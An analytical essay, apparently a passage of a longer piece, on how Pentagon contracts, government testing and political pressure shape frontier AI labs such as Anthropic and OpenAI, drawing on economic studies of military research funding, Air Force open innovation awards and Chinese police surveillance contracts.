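Losing the Pentagon's business would hardly matter to Anthropic unless other customers left too. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company warns investors in its prospectus that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers could delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts. But Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the first quarter, when Hegseth designated the company, and the third. This shows that the company could refuse the Pentagon's terms and still prosper. It doesn't disprove Anthropic's warning to the court that the government's measures could cost it billions, because revenue might have grown faster without the dispute.

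Anthropic's prospectus also suggests that commercial rivals influence its research more than the military does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the prospectus to mean that the core business plan is to have AI do AI research, and that the company will lose to its competitors if this fails. He also notes that a special class of share will let the founders largely run the company indefinitely. They could therefore resist shareholders who wanted them to make peace with the Pentagon.

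### Open and narrow requirements

Companies that depend less on the Pentagon's money might still change their products to meet its requirements. The best evidence on requirements comes from an Air Force programme that gives small firms research contracts. In its conventional competitions, officials specify the technology they want, such as a durable conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In 2018 the Air Force also began holding open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought it might need.

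Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, studied 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme. They compared firms just above the cut-off for winning with firms just below it. Comparing all winners with all losers would have been misleading, because better firms win more often and would probably have done well anyway. Evaluators score each proposal independently on its technology, team and commercial prospects, and the available budget determines how many proposals win. If there is money for 40 awards, the firms ranked 40th and 41st are likely to be very similar, but only the 40th gets a contract. If firms just above the cut-off later do much better than firms just below it, the award is probably the reason.

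This method, a regression discontinuity design, fails if evaluators can raise a favoured firm's score above the cut-off. That would have been difficult here because no single evaluator controlled the total score. The researchers also found no suspicious bunching of firms just above the cut-off, and firms on either side of it looked similar before the award.

Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of getting a later military contract outside the programme by 11.4 percentage points, from a typical level of about 17%. It also raised the chance of attracting venture capital by 12 points and of obtaining a patent by 8.9 points. Winning a conventional award improved none of these, but it did make a firm more likely to win further awards from the same programme. The researchers regard this as a sign that the programme was supporting firms that live on research grants.

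More money can't explain the difference, because an initial open award was worth about $50,000 and a conventional one $150,000. The kind of firm that applied explains only part of it, since open awards also helped firms that had previously entered conventional competitions, and conventional awards led to more patents when the topic was less specific. The researchers think open competitions let firms show uses for their technology that military officials had not considered. A firm can then show investors that a very large customer is interested. Anduril's first federal contract was an open award in 2019.

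The Small Business Technology Council, a trade group, criticised an early version of the study for not comparing the open competitions with the traditional programme, which it regarded as successful (SBTC (2022)). The later version makes that comparison, and the traditional programme does badly. Its awards did not lead to more patents or venture capital, which are arguably unfair measures of a coating that only the Air Force needs, but they did not lead to more military contracts either. Rathje worked for the Air Force, which had an interest in the reform's success.

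These results support Sankar's case against detailed requirements. They also suggest that narrow military requirements have little effect on technology outside the military, since firms that met them did not later patent more or attract more investors. They provide no support for less testing, because the researchers measured contracts, investment and patents, not whether the equipment worked in combat.

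The results may not apply to frontier labs. A $50,000 award can change how investors see a firm with 20 employees. Anthropic now earns that much about every 23 seconds and had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit at the end of September, so it does not need the Pentagon's endorsement.

The clearest effect of military requirements is that the labs make separate versions of their models for government, such as Claude Gov and ChatGPT Mil. The Pentagon sought fewer refusals in OpenAI's version. There is little sign that these requirements have changed the public models. But the military and public versions could be hard to keep separate, because a technique that makes a military model better at planning may also be useful to a shipping company.

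In March 2026 Warner and five other senators asked OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and xAI whether they had trained or tested the models they supplied for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight, or for bulk surveillance of Americans (U.S. Senate). They also asked for any test results. Full answers would be more informative on this question than any of the economic studies, because a developer trains a model for such a task deliberately and can confirm or deny having done so.

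### Defence research and private research

Military spending on research can raise or lower what private companies spend on their own research. A company that receives government funding might use it in place of its own money, or government projects might hire away the engineers a private project needs. Economists call this crowding out. The opposite, crowding in, can happen when the government pays for an expensive laboratory that makes other projects worthwhile, when discoveries spread to other firms, or when a company could not otherwise borrow enough.

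In *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) found strong evidence that government-funded research leads to more privately funded research, an effect called crowding in. When government-funded research in an industry or firm rose by 10%, privately funded research rose by about 5% to 6%. They used data on 26 industries in OECD countries, most of them rich, over 23 years, and on French firms from 1980 to 2015.

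Governments often fund research in industries that are already promising. If aircraft makers are about to invest heavily in a new engine, for example, public and private research may rise together without either causing the other. To address this problem, the researchers used changes in defence budgets caused by political or military events, such as the end of the Cold War or the attacks of 11 September 2001.

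Suppose a government doubles its defence research budget after an attack, and that aerospace usually gets 30% of that budget and textiles almost nothing. The researchers calculate how much extra each industry would receive if those shares stayed the same. They then check whether private research grows more in the industries with larger predicted increases, after allowing for worldwide trends in each industry and lasting differences between countries. The attack was unrelated to how promising aerospace research was, so if private aerospace research grows unusually fast, the defence money is a plausible cause.

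One weakness of the estimate is that a war also leads companies to expect larger orders. Aircraft makers might expand their research to win those orders, whether or not the government funds it. The estimate would then be a poor guide to the effect of research funding alone, though the extra research would still be an effect of military demand.

The sums are large in industries that work mainly for the military, such as aerospace. The US government spent about $3.03 billion on aerospace defence research in 2002, and the researchers estimate that this led companies to spend another $1.95 billion, or 64 cents for each public dollar. They also found that private research rose in the same industry in other countries. American military spending may therefore help foreign competitors too, which is relevant to the argument that a race justifies the spending.

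If the aerospace ratio applied to Anthropic, $100 million a year from the Pentagon would lead it to spend another $64 million on research. The company's operating expenses are running at about $70 billion a year, so this would add less than 0.1%. Even that is probably too high, because Anthropic has little trouble raising money and its computing costs are far beyond what the Pentagon could share. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts the company's commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, at $895.4 billion. Military work could also crowd out a small amount of research, since an engineer installing a model at a military headquarters isn't working on the next one.

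### Police cameras and commercial software

A government can give a company data as well as money. In China, police departments hire facial-recognition companies to process video from street cameras. The companies can use the video to train their software and then sell a version to shops that want to track customers. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tested whether this happens.

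The researchers identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms and matched them with nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Chinese companies must register new software with the government, so they could count each firm's products. They trained a program to sort the products into commercial and government software based on their descriptions, and it was about 72% accurate.

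A police contract also brings money, a reputation and useful contacts, any of which might help a company sell more software. To separate these benefits from the effect of the data, the researchers compared two groups of firms with police contracts. One group had "data-rich" contracts, from areas with an above-average number of recent surveillance cameras per person, and the other had contracts from areas with fewer. Both groups gained the ordinary benefits of a contract, but the first probably had access to much more video.

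Three years after their first police contract, firms with data-scarce contracts had released about 5.8 more commercial products than just before it, once the researchers allowed for general trends. Firms with data-rich contracts had released about 7.7 more. The estimated effect of the extra data is the difference between the two increases:

7.7 − 5.8 = 1.9 products

That is an increase of about 20% over the firms' earlier output. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 to 2.9 products. The firms with data-rich contracts also released 2.9 more products for government, so work for the state did not displace commercial software.

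Those firms were older and richer to begin with, which could bias the estimate. But the two groups were releasing commercial software at similar rates before their contracts, and the estimate hardly changed when the researchers allowed for each firm's age, funding and earlier output. Counting cameras is a rough way to measure data, since no one outside the companies knows how much video each received. The number of products is also a poor measure of their quality, though the result was similar when the researchers counted only major releases.

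*AI-tocracy*, a companion study by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, found that local unrest in China led officials to buy more facial recognition. Together, the two studies suggest that a government seeking technology for political control can also speed up the development of similar commercial technology.

The Chinese companies gained from police contracts mainly because they could use the same data or the same trained software for both government and commercial customers. That reason is much weaker for frontier labs with military contracts, because they cannot reuse the Pentagon's data as freely. OpenAI says it will not train its models on what people type into GenAI.mil. Anthropic cannot read the prompts that users enter on classified networks, and secrecy rules would stop any lab from putting classified reports into the training data of a public chatbot.

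Labs can more easily reuse what they learn about a model's weaknesses. If a lab learns that its model overlooks 30% of the military units in a set of reports, its engineers can write unclassified exercises that teach the same skill and use them to train every version. The labs' contracts provide for briefings to inform the development and release of their technology. In the Chinese study, firms with data-rich contracts also wrote more software for storing and handling data, which offers some support for this less direct effect. But nobody has shown that the Pentagon's briefings improved a public model.

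The labelling companies are more like the Chinese firms, because they handle the customer's images every day. Scale can't reuse a classified image for a commercial client, but its staff can reuse what they learn about labelling radar images.

The studies of defence research and of the Air Force programme appeared in journals in 2025, with the same main conclusions, but the evidence is old by the standards of this industry. The French data end in 2015, and the Chinese contracts and Air Force applications end in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. The newer evidence on frontier labs consists mainly of contracts, court records and Anthropic's prospectus. These show what the Pentagon asked for and how little it pays, but researchers have no comparison group of similar labs without military contracts. They may never find one, because there are only a handful of frontier labs and the leading American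 ones have all signed with the Pentagon.

### Thirty days from release to the armed forces

In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth told the CDAO to get suppliers' newest models to the military within 30 days of public release. He also made this a main criterion for choosing models in future. The deadline follows directly from the arms-race argument.

The deadline is counted from a model's public release, so it affects when the armed forces get the model rather than when the public does. It might slightly delay a public release if a company waited until its government version was ready, but companies are more likely to prepare both versions at once. The incentive is weak for a lab that earns a fraction of 1% of its revenue from the Pentagon, but stronger for a company such as Scale that adapts other developers' models for military customers.

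The Pentagon has found it hard to move that quickly. The wait for ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil lasted more than eight months. Adding a new supplier takes longer than updating an existing supplier's model, so the next versions may come faster. But officials may meet the deadline by testing less. Warner and his colleagues complained that the strategy showed "clear disregard" for meaningful testing and evaluation, as well as for legal oversight. A month is enough to repeat a set of automated tests on a new version, but probably not to find out how officers use it under pressure.

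### Early access and the Mythos release

Government experts have also tested new models before the public could use them. In August 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology announced that Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give its AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute, part of the civilian Commerce Department, would look for dangerous abilities. It could warn the companies but had no power to stop a release. This security review did not depend on whether the government bought anything.

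In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, because of what it called a leap in the model's hacking ability. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. An outside review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was real and about seven months ahead of the trend. It expressed less confidence that the model was much better at finding flaws in practice.

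Military purchasing is a poor explanation for this decision. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a security risk and was removing its products at the time. Anthropic was also offering the model to many organisations for defensive work. A formal review doesn't explain the decision either, because the 2024 agreement gave officials no power to hold a model back.

The company's own caution is the best explanation, though probably not the only one. Amodei held talks at the White House that April, and officials may have told him what they wanted. Restricting the model also helped Anthropic by drawing attention to how powerful it was and by saving computing power, which the company was buying at high short-term prices by the summer. But a company that cared only about revenue would have had good reason to sell its best model more widely.

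On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The restriction had lasted about two months, while Anthropic looked for a way to sell the model's other abilities without giving every customer its hacking ability. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, the delay used up less than a third of the lead, which counts against the claim that competition leaves no time for caution.

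### When review is not quite voluntary

The review is formally voluntary, so a lab can refuse to submit its model, or submit it and ignore the advice. But every lab has seen Hegseth use a law against saboteurs to punish a company that turned down his terms. The review has the most influence over companies that fear what will happen if they decline, and they might agree without officials having to threaten them.

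The government soon acted more directly. Fortune (2026) described a mid-June standoff between the administration and Anthropic over a government order. In the article, David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, argued that such reactive regulation has a "chilling effect" on research. He suggested that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear that a similar order would cost it billions in revenue, and that foreign customers might look for suppliers in their own countries. He expected the two sides to settle within 48 hours but to be arguing again six weeks later.

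Linthicum thinks the government intervenes because companies have built something powerful enough to frighten people. That reason to regulate would also apply to a lab that had never sold anything to the armed forces. But an administration already fighting a company over a military contract may be quicker to act against it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that government "attitudes" towards the company, as well as government actions, could cost it revenue, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

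OpenAI kept releasing models. Mowshowitz lists its impressive Astra model as one reason Anthropic had a difficult third quarter. Linthicum may still be right about smaller delays, because outsiders seldom hear when a company puts off a launch by a few weeks to avoid trouble with the government.
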